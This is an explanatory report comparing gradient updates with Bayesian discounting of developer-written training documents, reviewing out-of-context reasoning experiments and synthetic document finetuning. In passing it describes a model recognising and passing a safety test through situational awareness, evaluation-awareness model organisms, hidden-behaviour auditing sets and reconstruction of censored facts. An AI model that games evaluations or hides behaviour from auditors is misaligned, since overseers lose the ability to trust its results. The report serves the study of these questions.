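# Gradient-based learning and rational updating on training data about oneself

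## What a gradient update does with a document, and what a rational reader would do

Developers train language models on large collections of text, and some of that text is about language models. It includes news reports, research papers and novels about thinking machines, as well as documents that developers write hoping that a model trained on them will take on a certain trait or opinion. A person who learned that a document had this origin would give it less weight as evidence, because the developer would probably have written it whether or not it was true. It is an open question whether a language model does anything comparable and, if so, at what point between its training and its use.

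Nothing in the training procedure corresponds to a model reading documents and deciding which of them to believe, although people often describe training that way. Comparing the procedure with the rule a rational reader would follow helps show why.

### Training and inference

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model, formally, as just a probability distribution over the next token given the text before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes the distribution in a forward pass, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns the text so far into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Inference means running a trained model with its weights fixed. A chatbot writes its answer by repeating the forward pass, adding one token each time, so it can write out some reasoning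 before it states a conclusion.

A model typically starts with random weights. Training then adjusts them in ways that should improve its predictions of tokens, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*. At each position in a training document, the forward pass assigns some probability p to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is −log p, which is about 3.9 when p is 0.02 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The training program computes the direction in which changing the weights would lower the loss fastest, and takes a small step that way, called a gradient update. Pretraining consists of a very large number of these steps on broad collections of text. Finetuning continues with the same kind of step on a smaller, chosen set, such as sample dialogues or documents about the model itself.

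When a model is updated on a document, all the tokens are supplied and the model writes nothing, so it cannot remark that a passage looks planted. In a forum thread, *Florian Dietz's Shortform*, one commenter used this point to argue against the idea that a model could notice its own training, saying that gradient descent does not produce the "thinking tokens" in which a model might react. Another asked whether finetuning by reinforcement learning is different. It is, because the model then trains on text it wrote itself, including its reasoning. The first commenter was right about ordinary training on documents. The computation in the forward pass may well detect that a text is odd, but it cannot stop the update.

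In this report, a model believes a claim to the extent that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Testers can check this behaviour, and calling it belief doesn't imply that the model ever considered whether the claim was true.

### The rational reader's rule

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence. In the finite form that Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, states, it is the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses. Write the theorem once for a claim and once for its denial, divide the one by the other, and the sum cancels. What remains is

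posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A reader might start with odds of 1:4, a probability of 20%, that a certain model always tells users when it is unsure. She then finds ten articles that make this claim, and she judges each three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If she also treats the articles as independent, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Her odds become 59,049:4, and her probability rises above 99.9%.

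Now suppose she learns that the model's developer commissioned all ten. The developer likes the trait, and would commission the articles with probability 0.9 if the model had it, to strengthen it, and with probability 0.6 if the model lacked it, to instil it. Once commissioned, the writers produce ten favourable articles in either case. The articles are therefore evidence only that the commission took place, and together they have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds move from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability from 20% to about 27%. If the same commission had produced a hundred articles, the probability would still be about 27%. If the developer were equally likely to commission them in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

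This is rational discounting: giving a document less evidential weight because it would probably have been written whether or not its claim were true. It does not require the reader to think the developer dishonest, or the claim false. She needs only an estimate of how the documents came to exist. (The example also treats the claim as settled before anyone reads the articles. For a model that trains on descriptions of itself this can fail, since the training may bring about what the text describes.)

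### One update of the output layer

By the last step of a forward pass, the earlier layers have turned the text so far into a list of numbers h, the model's internal state at that point. The output layer holds a list of weights w_v, the same length as h, for each token v in the vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product w_v·h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

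Suppose the next token in the training document is y, and the model gave it probability p. The loss −log p equals minus the score of y, plus the logarithm of that total. If the score of y goes up slightly, the loss changes at the rate −1 + p, or −(1 − p). Since the score is w_y·h, the gradient with respect to the weights w_y is −(1 − p)h. A step of size η against the gradient replaces w_y with

w_y + η(1 − p)h

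Later a user asks a question, and the model's internal state on that question is h′. The score of y used to be w_y·h′. It has now changed by

η(1 − p)(h·h′)

Of the three factors, the developer chose η, and 1 − p is large when the token was unexpected. The dot product h·h′ is large when the model's state on the question resembles its state on the training text.

With η = 0.5 and p = 0.02, one update raises the score of y by 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.441 on a question where h·h′ = 0.9, and by 0.098 on one where h·h′ = 0.2. The table extends the example to ten updates on documents that all put the model in the same state and continue with the same token. It assumes that states have length 1, that y also starts at a probability of 2% on the questions, and that there are so many rival tokens that the slight fall in each one's score hardly matters.

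| | h·h′ = 0.9 | h·h′ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score after one update | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Probability of the token on the question after one update | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Rise in score after ten updates | 3.64 | 0.81 |
| Probability after ten updates | 44% | 4.4% |

The example is much simpler than real training. It follows one token, where a document has hundreds, and updates only the output layer, where a real model also updates all the layers beneath it. It uses plain gradient steps, whereas developers use optimisers that rescale them, and η is far larger than in practice so that the effect of a single step is visible. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version, building on the framework in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025). To a first-order approximation, one update changes the log-probability of another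 token by the sum of two terms. The first is the output-layer product just derived, which includes the errors on both tokens. The second carries the same errors back through the earlier layers, and it matters when the training text and the question share a meaning but few words. Ren, Deng and colleagues used the formula to match English exam questions with their translations, and on a small Qwen model, adding an approximation of the second term raised accuracy from 0.488 to 0.625 on one set of questions.

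The same holds over a whole training run. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) revives an algebraic result from the 1960s about linear layers trained by gradient descent. Such a layer's output is exactly the output of its initial weights plus the sum of all the error signals from training, each multiplied by the dot product between the present input and the training input that produced the error. If the present input is orthogonal to every training input, training contributes nothing to the output.

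An update depends on the current weights, the tokens and the optimiser's settings. These formulas have no term for the author's motive or for either probability in the reader's ratio, which compares the chance of the document if its claim is true with the chance if it is false. If a sincere author and a commissioned one write the same text, the resulting updates are identical.

The comparison is clearer in logarithms, where the reader's rule is also a sum. Each article that she takes to be independent adds log 3, about 1.10, to her log-odds, while the whole commissioned batch adds log 1.5, about 0.41, once. In the example, a single update adds 0.441 to a token's score, which is close to 0.41 by coincidence, and ten updates add 3.64. These numbers measure different things, because a token's score is not a degree of confidence in a claim. The additions also shrink for different reasons. The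 reader stops adding because the articles share an origin. The updates shrink only because p rises as the model gets better at predicting the text, so they would shrink in the same way if the text came from ten independent and honest witnesses who used the same words.

A confident prior does not protect the model either. If the weights strongly favour some other token, p is close to zero and 1 − p is close to its maximum. Ren and colleagues show that updates push hardest against what the model already predicts when the target is unlikely and the model's prediction is concentrated elsewhere.

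### How framing enters

The framing of a document still matters, because words at the top are part of the text so far and so alter both h and p. Suppose the heading "exercise written to train a chatbot" shifts the model's state on a sentence below it, so that the state's dot product with the state on a plain question falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The rise in score then falls from 0.441 to 0.098. If the heading also makes the sentence easier to predict, so that p is 0.6 rather than 0.02, the rise is only 0.04. From outside, this would look very much like discounting. But a heading such as "confirmed by independent auditors" could have the same effect if it made the state equally unlike the state on a plain question, because no rule in the arithmetic ties the size of the step to the reliability of the source.

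Experiments on labelled pretraining data show that such effects are real and sometimes large. The earliest, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, which sharply reduced how much knowledge the models stored. Putting a special token, similar to a web domain name, in front of the useful documents recovered part of the loss, although nothing indicated which documents were the useful ones. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each document's web address needed 60 billion training tokens to reach the test results that ordinary pretraining reached with 100 billion. Scores for educational quality, which state a document's worth directly, gave no noticeable speed-up when supplied in the same way.

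It is less clear why a label of origin helps. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that topic labels written by a model worked about as well as web addresses, but in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* topic labels had no effect. Perhaps the labels differed in how finely they divided the documents. The earlier work suggests that labels help by grouping documents and, more tentatively, that the model learns to prioritise groups that have proved useful. If that is right, ordinary training can change how strongly a model learns from later training text, an effect known as implicit meta-learning. However, all three experiments measured stored knowledge or test scores, and none tested whether a model gives less credit to an author with an interest in the outcome.

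### Gradient descent as Bayesian inference

A serious objection comes from a respectable body of theory which holds that gradient descent is itself a form of Bayesian inference. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) makes a strong version of this claim, that anyone who trains a neural network in the usual way may be performing implicit, approximate Bayesian inference, knowingly or not. If so, the contrast between the update and the rational reader might seem to disappear.

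The theory goes back to results such as those of Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They considered stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, where each step uses a small random sample of the data. The weights first move towards a low point of the loss and then bounce around it. Mandt and colleagues showed how to choose the step size and sample size so that the distribution of the weights as they bounce comes as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior. The derivation assumes Gaussian noise of constant shape, small steps, and a roughly quadratic loss near the low point. They acknowledge that these assumptions often fail early in training. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) similarly states that the process would match sampling from a posterior if the noise in the gradients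 were the same everywhere and in every direction.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea directly. For each setting, they trained between ten thousand and a million small networks until these made no errors on the training data, then counted how often each possible labelling of a set of test items occurred. They compared these counts with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution you would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. The counts closely matched the estimate across several architectures and datasets, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. The networks did two-way classification of items like handwritten digits and film reviews, so they were very different from a large language model, but the results are good evidence that the Bayesian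 reading is more than a metaphor.

Even if the reading holds for language models too, it does not produce the discount, because the posterior measures how well hypotheses fit the training data, not whether the data is true. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the likelihood of a function is 1 if it reproduces every training label and 0 otherwise. If someone had mislabelled an image, every function that labelled it correctly would have had a posterior of zero. For a language model, the likelihood is the probability that a setting of the weights gives to the training text. The competing hypotheses are ways of continuing text, so a false sentence that appears ten thousand times is excellent evidence that such sentences get written.

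The commissioned articles are an example of this. Two settings of the weights can reproduce the ten articles equally well, even if one makes the model answer questions as if the claim were true and the other as if it were false. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior over weights and any other text that bears on the questions. It is not irrational to treat the ten articles as ten observations if the aim is to predict the eleventh. The mistake is to infer that what the articles say is true because text like them is common.

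Wu similarly accepts that small models trained on artificial tasks can match exact Bayesian predictions very closely, but argues that this does not show that gradient training is Bayesian updating over the weights. A model whose evidence all comes from written reports can also predict the reports accurately and still misjudge the world they describe. Wu cites text-only models as one example, because their ideas of the colours of objects follow how often people write about a colour more closely than what people say when asked. Modelling how reports are written and selected could correct the error, but Wu writes that "ordinary updating alone does not identify which distribution its evidence samples."

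### Prediction rewards knowing who writes what

Wu's qualification matters because predicting text well calls for just such a model of how reports come about. Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe one set of propositions, one third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier could then identify an author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. The network had learned the distinction without being trained to recognise authors, because an author's type helps to predict the next sentence.

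The principle holds well beyond this toy example. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model on sequences that each came from a newly generated artificial language. The best possible predictor of such data keeps a Bayesian posterior over languages that narrows as more of the sequence comes in. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found something close to this inside a trained network, whose internal states represented the correct probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generated its data. So language models do perform a recognisable kind of Bayesian updating about the source of a text, within the forward pass, as they move through that text.

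A model can track how truthful a source is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful authors by features their texts share. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for a statistical pattern that would make this useful for prediction. In an annotated corpus of news articles, about 2% of the described events had certainly not happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that has detected one falsehood can therefore lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to another. Small networks trained on data with this pattern learned to separate true from false statements internally.

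In the setup of Ravfogel and colleagues, however, "true" means the answer that training data most often gives for a subject. If a developer supplied thousands of documents making the same false claim about an obscure subject, such as a model nobody has yet written about, that claim would become the most frequent answer and so count as true by this standard.

Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who disagree need not hold any belief as a whole, since the beliefs belong to the various authors it can imitate. This fits a freshly pretrained model well, but it fits less well once further training has given the model one assistant's voice, because testers can then check whether the assistant answers consistently. Even if a model represents the author of a text, it may not be able to use that representation in an answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports from earlier work that language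 models are weak and biased judges when asked directly whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Some models err towards answering "person" and others towards answering "AI".

The forward pass also runs during training, so the model's knowledge of authors can affect the update. If its state h on a commissioned article reflects "promotional text from a developer", the update will strengthen the claim mostly for states that resemble h. The model would then learn what such developers write without changing its answers to ordinary questions to match. But the formula equally allows h and h′ to overlap heavily because both concern the same model and the same trait, in which case the claim would spread to ordinary questions too.

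### Where discounting could happen

If the update itself does no discounting, discounting could still happen in three other places. The most obvious is reasoning at inference. When a document is in context (the text the model is reading now), the model can write down who produced it and why before answering. Researchers have begun to study this with sources whose record is known. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) supplies a record for invented informants in the prompt and examines which claims the model applies it to. Earlier work discussed in that paper distinguishes two failures. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge this correctly but make too little use of the judgement.

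However, a training document is usually not in the prompt. The model might still discount the document's claims through out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on or combines facts from training documents that are not in the current input. The weights might hold the claim from the ten articles and, from different documents, the fact that developers commission such articles. To discount the claim, the model would have to combine the two when someone asks about the trait.

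The remaining place is earlier training that shapes how the model learns or reasons afterwards. Such training might change how strongly text from certain sources affects the model, or it might instil a reasoning disposition, a trained tendency to reason at inference about who wrote a text and why. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives some support for the second possibility. On a task of recommending flights to users whose preferences the model had to infer, finetuning on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, but finetuning on the correct answers did not. A habit of weighing evidence may therefore depend on training examples that show the uncertainty a good reasoner would have had, which correct answers alone leave out.

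## A chatbot that follows a description it has only read in training

The question of discounting arises only if a description of a model in its training data can change how the model behaves when the prompt doesn't repeat the description. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this with made-up chatbots in *Taken out of context* (2023). They were concerned more broadly with situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model and of how people train, test and use it. A model could learn this from papers and code in its training data, then use it to pass a safety test that it recognised. That would require out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt doesn't supply, so they measured a simple form of it.

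### The Pangolin experiments

The test used seven fictional chatbots with one habit each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark answers the name of a country with its international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The finetuning data described these habits but contained no sample replies from any of the seven. After finetuning, the researchers gave the model a short prompt saying that Pangolin had received the input "What's the weather like?" and let it continue as Pangolin. A reply in German counted as correct. The prompt did not mention German, so the model had to get that from its training. The researchers also checked samples of the output and found no case where the model wrote out the description before answering.

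They used four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and two sizes of LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023. All six were base models, with no training in following instructions.

Standard finetuning failed when the researchers trained the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each description. Its average accuracy over the seven tasks was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Next they added three more chatbots, with 50 examples of each one at work, so that the model could learn that such descriptions predict behaviour. Accuracy on the original seven tasks reached 37% with the usual prompt and 42% with a prompt in the same format as the examples, but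 the examples did not help without the rewordings.

Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. With the prompt used in the main version of the test, the largest GPT-3 always produced Quokka's sentence and gave the right calling code about 60% of the time, but it never answered in German, which is the best-known example from this work.

Berglund and colleagues did not determine why rewording helps. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is based on how gradient updates are computed. The model takes longer to learn to predict 300 different wordings than 300 copies of one sentence, so the updates shrink more slowly. The varied wordings also put the model in many different states, some of which may resemble its state on the test question.

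A rational reader would learn almost nothing from the rewordings, because they all derive from one description and so, like the ten commissioned articles, count as one piece of evidence. But the rise from 6% to 17% doesn't show that the models became more confident in the claim. They could recall a description much more easily than they could act on it, and with enough data even the smallest could recall the descriptions almost perfectly. The rewordings may have made the claim easier to use without making it more credible, and a test of behaviour alone can't distinguish greater ease of use from greater confidence.

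With the usual prompt, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest. Part of the improvement with size comes from a general skill, because larger models also did better when the description was in the prompt. Models of every size did worse without the description in the prompt.

In a harder version, the prompt referred to Pangolin only indirectly, for instance as the assistant made by Latent, a fictional company. Some training documents stated that Latent makes Pangolin and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none connected Latent with German. The best score in this two-hop test was 9%, from the larger LLaMA model, except on the German task, where GPT-3 models given one particular prompt were right more often than not. That is hard to explain unless they combined the two facts. The models of 2023 could seldom combine facts in this way, and discounting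 the commissioned articles would also require working out that the second fact weakens the first.

### Two sources, one of them more reliable

The descriptions so far were all accurate. Real training data also contains outdated and dishonest claims about AI systems, and Berglund and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn which sources to follow. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one of the two sources. They defined the reliability of TechNews as the share of these 40 chatbots for which the unattributed descriptions matched its own. At 75%, for example, they matched TechNews on 30 chatbots and BusinessNews on 10. The largest GPT-3 then had to state what the other 20 chatbots do.

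| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had clearly learned which source the unattributed text tended to agree with, but it's less clear how precisely it weighed the two sources. At 75% reliability, a reader who knew the record would put the odds at 3:1 in favour of TechNews on a new chatbot. If she always gave the likelier answer, she would match TechNews every time, and if she answered in proportion to her confidence, she would match it 75% of the time. The model's 92% lies between these, so we can't tell from it how confident the model was. The test also covered only recall, and early results were inconclusive when the researchers asked models to act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described.

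In the training data, text without a source usually continued in the way TechNews described, and a model that learns this regularity predicts the data better. The model doesn't need to judge anyone's motive to learn it, and the data contained no information about who ran the two sources or what they wanted. If the researchers had swapped the names, the updates would have favoured BusinessNews just as readily.

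The rational reader of the commissioned articles, by contrast, had no track record to judge them by, only the developer's aims. A track record can also mislead, because if the developer wrote the unattributed text too and made it agree with the articles, the articles would look perfectly reliable by the measure used here. Later experiments that replaced the named sources with random tags showed a similar effect on how strongly models internalise text, meaning how far they come to treat its content as true when answering related questions.

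### When descriptions and examples disagree

In the Pangolin experiments, no example in the data conflicted with the descriptions. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested what happens when the two conflict. It illustrates the problem with a model that must write a weather report for London in 2050. The model could copy the temperatures of the reports in its training data, or raise them because scientific papers in the same data predict warming.

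In their first experiment, Meinke and Evans finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refused every medical question about a part of the body but gave advice about broken objects. The training data also included statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts that were absent from the conversations, and that it should refuse to do so for other held-out items. They compared this model with one trained on the conversations alone, and measured how far the statements shifted the log-odds of an answer beginning with "Sure" rather than "Sorry" in the recommended direction.

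Over 20 runs, the average shift was 0.58 (95% confidence interval ±0.36). The paper equates this with a rise from a 1% chance of answering "Sure" to 3%. That seems too high, because a shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to 1.8%. At either figure, the model would still refuse almost every time.

In the second experiment, models wrote short profiles of schoolteachers in various countries. In one version, 80% of the example teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Other versions reversed the pattern. For a few countries without examples, the data included general statements, such as that most teachers there are women. Every model shifted towards these statements. The table shows the shifts alongside the accuracy of the same GPT-3 models in the Pangolin test.

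| GPT-3 model | Accuracy in the test of Berglund and colleagues | Shift in log-odds in the test of Meinke and Evans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters | 10% | 0.31 |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 0.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 0.36 |
| 175 billion | 37% | 0.52 |

The two columns measure different things, but model size made less difference in the second test. Llama-2 7B had the largest shift, at 1.46, compared with 0.99 for Llama-2 13B. If a model would otherwise write 20% of a country's teachers as women, a shift of 0.52 raises that to about 30%, and a shift of 1.46 raises it to about 52%. A model that simply followed the statements would reach roughly 90%.

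The models drew on the meaning of the statements, at least to some extent, and not just on a country's name appearing near the word "female", although the examples had more influence. Meinke and Evans tested this in several ways. They asked about capital cities instead of countries, made statements that mentioned only a country's large cities, and replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words like "men" and "women". The shifts became smaller but stayed positive, and most were still statistically significant. For the largest GPT-3, they fell from 0.52 to between 0.22 and 0.35.

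### During training or at inference

Meinke and Evans also considered two possibilities for when the reasoning happens. A model might store the statements and work out their consequences when someone asks a question, within the forward pass and without writing anything down. Or it might derive the consequences during finetuning and only retrieve them at inference.

On the first account, the model answers the question about Latent's assistant by retrieving two separate facts from its weights in one forward pass, first that Latent makes Pangolin and then that Pangolin answers in German. On the second, training on the two facts has already made German more likely for Latent's assistant, so the model doesn't need to combine them when it answers. In *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, slides from a 2023 talk, Evans compares a model of this second kind with one trained directly on the conclusion.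 The two should behave alike and have similar internal representations.

Deriving a fact during training doesn't require deliberation. An update on one sentence also changes how the model responds to inputs that put it in a similar state, and some of these changes may amount to conclusions that follow from the sentence.

The experiments can't distinguish between the two accounts, because they compare finished models, and a shift in the log-odds looks the same however it arose. Meinke and Evans left this question to future work. In a more recent primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), Evans assumes that a model combines two separately learned facts in the forward pass. He allows that when a model infers a pattern from many examples, part of the reasoning could happen during training.

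This difference affects how a model can discount a claim after learning that its sources were commissioned. Suppose a model trains on the commissioned articles first, and only later on a document that reveals the commission. If it works out the claim's consequences at inference, the commission can still count against the claim, because both facts are available when the question comes. If earlier updates have already strengthened the answers that follow from the claim, learning about the commission does not automatically undo them. The model would have to take the commission into account separately for each of those answers.

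### Recognising oneself in a description

The Pangolin prompts supplied the chatbot's name, so the model never had to work out that a description applied to it. A document about someone doesn't affect their behaviour unless they work out that it is about them. Berglund and colleagues borrow an illustration from philosophy, in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take medication every day. He doesn't take any, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

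Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the test by showing the model a chatbot's behaviour and asking for the chatbot's name. Abduction means inferring the hypothesis that best explains an observation. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies showed one of these behaviours, for example by all being in German, and asked what its name was and how it behaves.

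With no replies in the prompt, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84% of the time, and chose the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time. If these rates are read as probabilities, the German replies raised the odds of "Pangolin" from about 1:1 to more than 5:1. The replies appeared only in the prompt, so the model must have connected them to the name at inference, using a description stored in its weights.

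The result did not extend to the other two chatbots, Albatross and Axolotl. GPT-4o rarely identified either, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's style of reply than before. Imran and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because those names have longer token sequences, but that would not explain why GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour. GPT-4o mini's results did not support abduction for any of the three chatbots, which they tentatively attribute to the model's size.

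In a second experiment, the researchers also trained the model on examples of the behaviour. They took a GPT-4o model that had trained on the chatbot descriptions and finetuned it in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. They did the same with a copy that had never trained on the descriptions. The model that had trained on them took four rounds to reach the point where half the words in its replies began with vowels, while the copy took all seven. On GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

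The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-4o learned faster because it had identified itself as Axolotl. It named itself Axolotl more often in rounds one to five than before the first round, and from round three onwards it chose Axolotl more often than any other chatbot. But the naming peaked in round two and mostly declined after that, falling below its starting level by round six, whereas the behaviour increased most sharply from round four. Imran and colleagues mention that new training may have overwritten the descriptions, in which case the decline would not count against abduction. Even then, the link between the name and the faster learning would remain unproven.

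Berglund and colleagues had already found a larger effect on later training, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. They asked the smaller LLaMA model to review films as Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive review and 10 more for writing in German. A version that had never been trained on descriptions of Pangolin did not find the bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. A version trained on them wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and earned about 9.2. Reinforcement can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and in the earlier test this model had answered in German 9% of the time. A description with a weak effect on behaviour can therefore have a large one later, if further training rewards what it describes.

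Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms for their results. The model may reason in hidden steps, from German replies to the habit of answering in German, and from that habit to Pangolin. Or training may have placed the name and the habit so close together in the model's internal representations that one activates the other. They point out that only hidden reasoning would let a model answer a question like which chatbot would *not* have produced these replies, but they didn't test whether the model could do this.

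### What later work has found

The failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models. Evans now says GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at multi-step reasoning from stored facts, and he recommends starting with newer results on that topic. It took longer to settle whether models learn skills from descriptions. The introduction to *Programming by Backprop* (2025) still called it an open question whether they can learn procedures that training data describes but does not demonstrate.

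In other work, models were trained on a behaviour and formed a description of themselves that nobody had written into their training data. A model finetuned on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure, according to the review of earlier findings in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). Some models also generalise from a narrow habit to a whole character; one trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if it were living in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) lists a similar case, in which models trained to choose the risky option could report that they were risky.

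Training on descriptions has become a standard research tool. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), researchers train a model on many model-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. The 300 rewordings of 2023 were a small version of this method. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models for testing methods of detecting hidden behaviour, used 40,000 documents for each behaviour, built around a fictional story in which researchers discover the behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used SDF to make a model add a particular marker to its outputs. Its pipeline generated 40 ideas for each combination of 11 key facts and 75 document types, 33,000 ideas in total, and wrote up to ten documents for each idea.

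Two papers from 2025 give reasons for caution about out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* trained models on simple relations, such as a < b and b < c, and tested whether they could infer that a < c. The models mostly beat chance but were not consistent. *Generalization or Hallucination?* studied five language models and argues that out-of-context reasoning works by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other. If so, the same process lets a model generalise correctly from a new fact and makes it invent false ones.

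If a model mostly learns associations, that is a weak basis for discounting the claims in the commissioned articles. The model could associate the trait they describe with the developer's habit of commissioning such articles without becoming less inclined to affirm the trait. The association alone doesn't determine whether the commission should count for or against the claim.

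## Working out a fact that no single training document states

In the Pangolin experiments, some training document always stated the chatbot's habit. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) left out any such statement and gave models only scattered evidence. The concern was that a developer censoring training data might delete every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to piece it together. The same ability matters for discounting, because a document written to shape a model may not state its purpose, and the model might have to infer that purpose from clues spread over many documents.

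### Cities, coins and functions

Each document in the first task gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a city with a made-up name. One stated that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Every place on a large circle fits that description, so no single document identifies the city, but several together do. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, so that the model couldn't just pick a nearby city. They gave made-up names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and finetuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents per city.

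When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning first. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, although the training documents never mentioned food. Their estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, and their estimates for nearby cities, which the training data had excluded, were worse.

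The coin task required pooling far more documents. Each one recorded flips of a named coin, and some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. One flip is very weak evidence of which kind a coin is, since heads is only 8/7 times as likely with the second kind. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that a model would need at least 122 flips to distinguish them with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on an 80% coin gave "0.8" a consistently higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

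In the function task, GPT-3.5 was trained on individual input-output pairs from 19 arithmetic functions with random names. It could then write correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions, and it could invert functions although the training examples always gave the input first. It also learned functions like x + 883, which can't have appeared often in its earlier training data. It struggled with formulas that both multiply and add, and it was weak at combining two functions it had learned. It beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% on sums and differences.

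In a harder variant, the functions had no names. Each document used one of two hidden functions, and the model had to identify the pair afterwards. It performed poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers trained both models on.

### Whether the model reasoned while it trained

Putting the same evidence in the prompt worked much less well than finetuning. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training documents in context and did not let it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed to identify the cities and the coins. On the function tasks it beat the baselines but did worse than the finetuned models. The comparison favours finetuning, because the finetuned models saw up to 32,000 relevant documents and the researchers chose the tasks to show what finetuning can do. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than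 GPT-3.5 with the documents in context. Still, going from 10 documents to 200 barely helped, so having fewer documents probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

They conclude from this that finetuning had probably already put the answer into the weights. If the finetuned model had only memorised the documents and worked out the city when someone asked, it would have done from memory, in a single forward pass, what it could not do with the documents in its prompt. Meinke and Evans could not tell whether their models derived consequences during training or at inference, but for this kind of fact the evidence suggests the model derives it during training.

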